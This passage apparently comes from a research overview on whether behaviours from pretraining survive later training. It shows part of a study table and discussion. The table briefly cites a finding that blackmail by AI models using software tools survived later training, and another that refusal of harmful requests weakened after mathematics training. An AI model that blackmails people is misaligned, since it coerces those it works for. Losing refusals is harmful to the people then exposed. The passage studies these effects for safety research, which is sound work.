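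| Kutasov and colleagues | Blackmail while using software tools | Hardly, mostly ordinary chats | Survived | Yes |
| Maini and colleagues | Refusing harmful requests | No, only mathematics | Weakened sharply | No |
| OpenAI | Effects of documents about AIs | No | Faded outside similar questions | No |

In all four failures, a behaviour weakened or disappeared although later training had not covered it. Direct coverage is therefore good evidence that a behaviour will at least be suppressed, but a lack of coverage is poor evidence that it will last. A likely reason is that different behaviours share parameters. For example, training on mathematics also changes parameters that the model uses to refuse requests. The harmful-compliance result may not be a real failure, because the models may never have learned that behaviour properly.

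For ordinary harmful text, the rule suggests that insults and dangerous instructions should mostly disappear from an assistant's chats, because safety training covers them directly. They are more likely to remain in rarely tested languages or in long tasks with software tools. Earlier text can also affect how a model extends its post-training to new situations. *Model spec midtraining* reports that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were first trained on documents that explained the behaviour in the fine-tuning examples differently.
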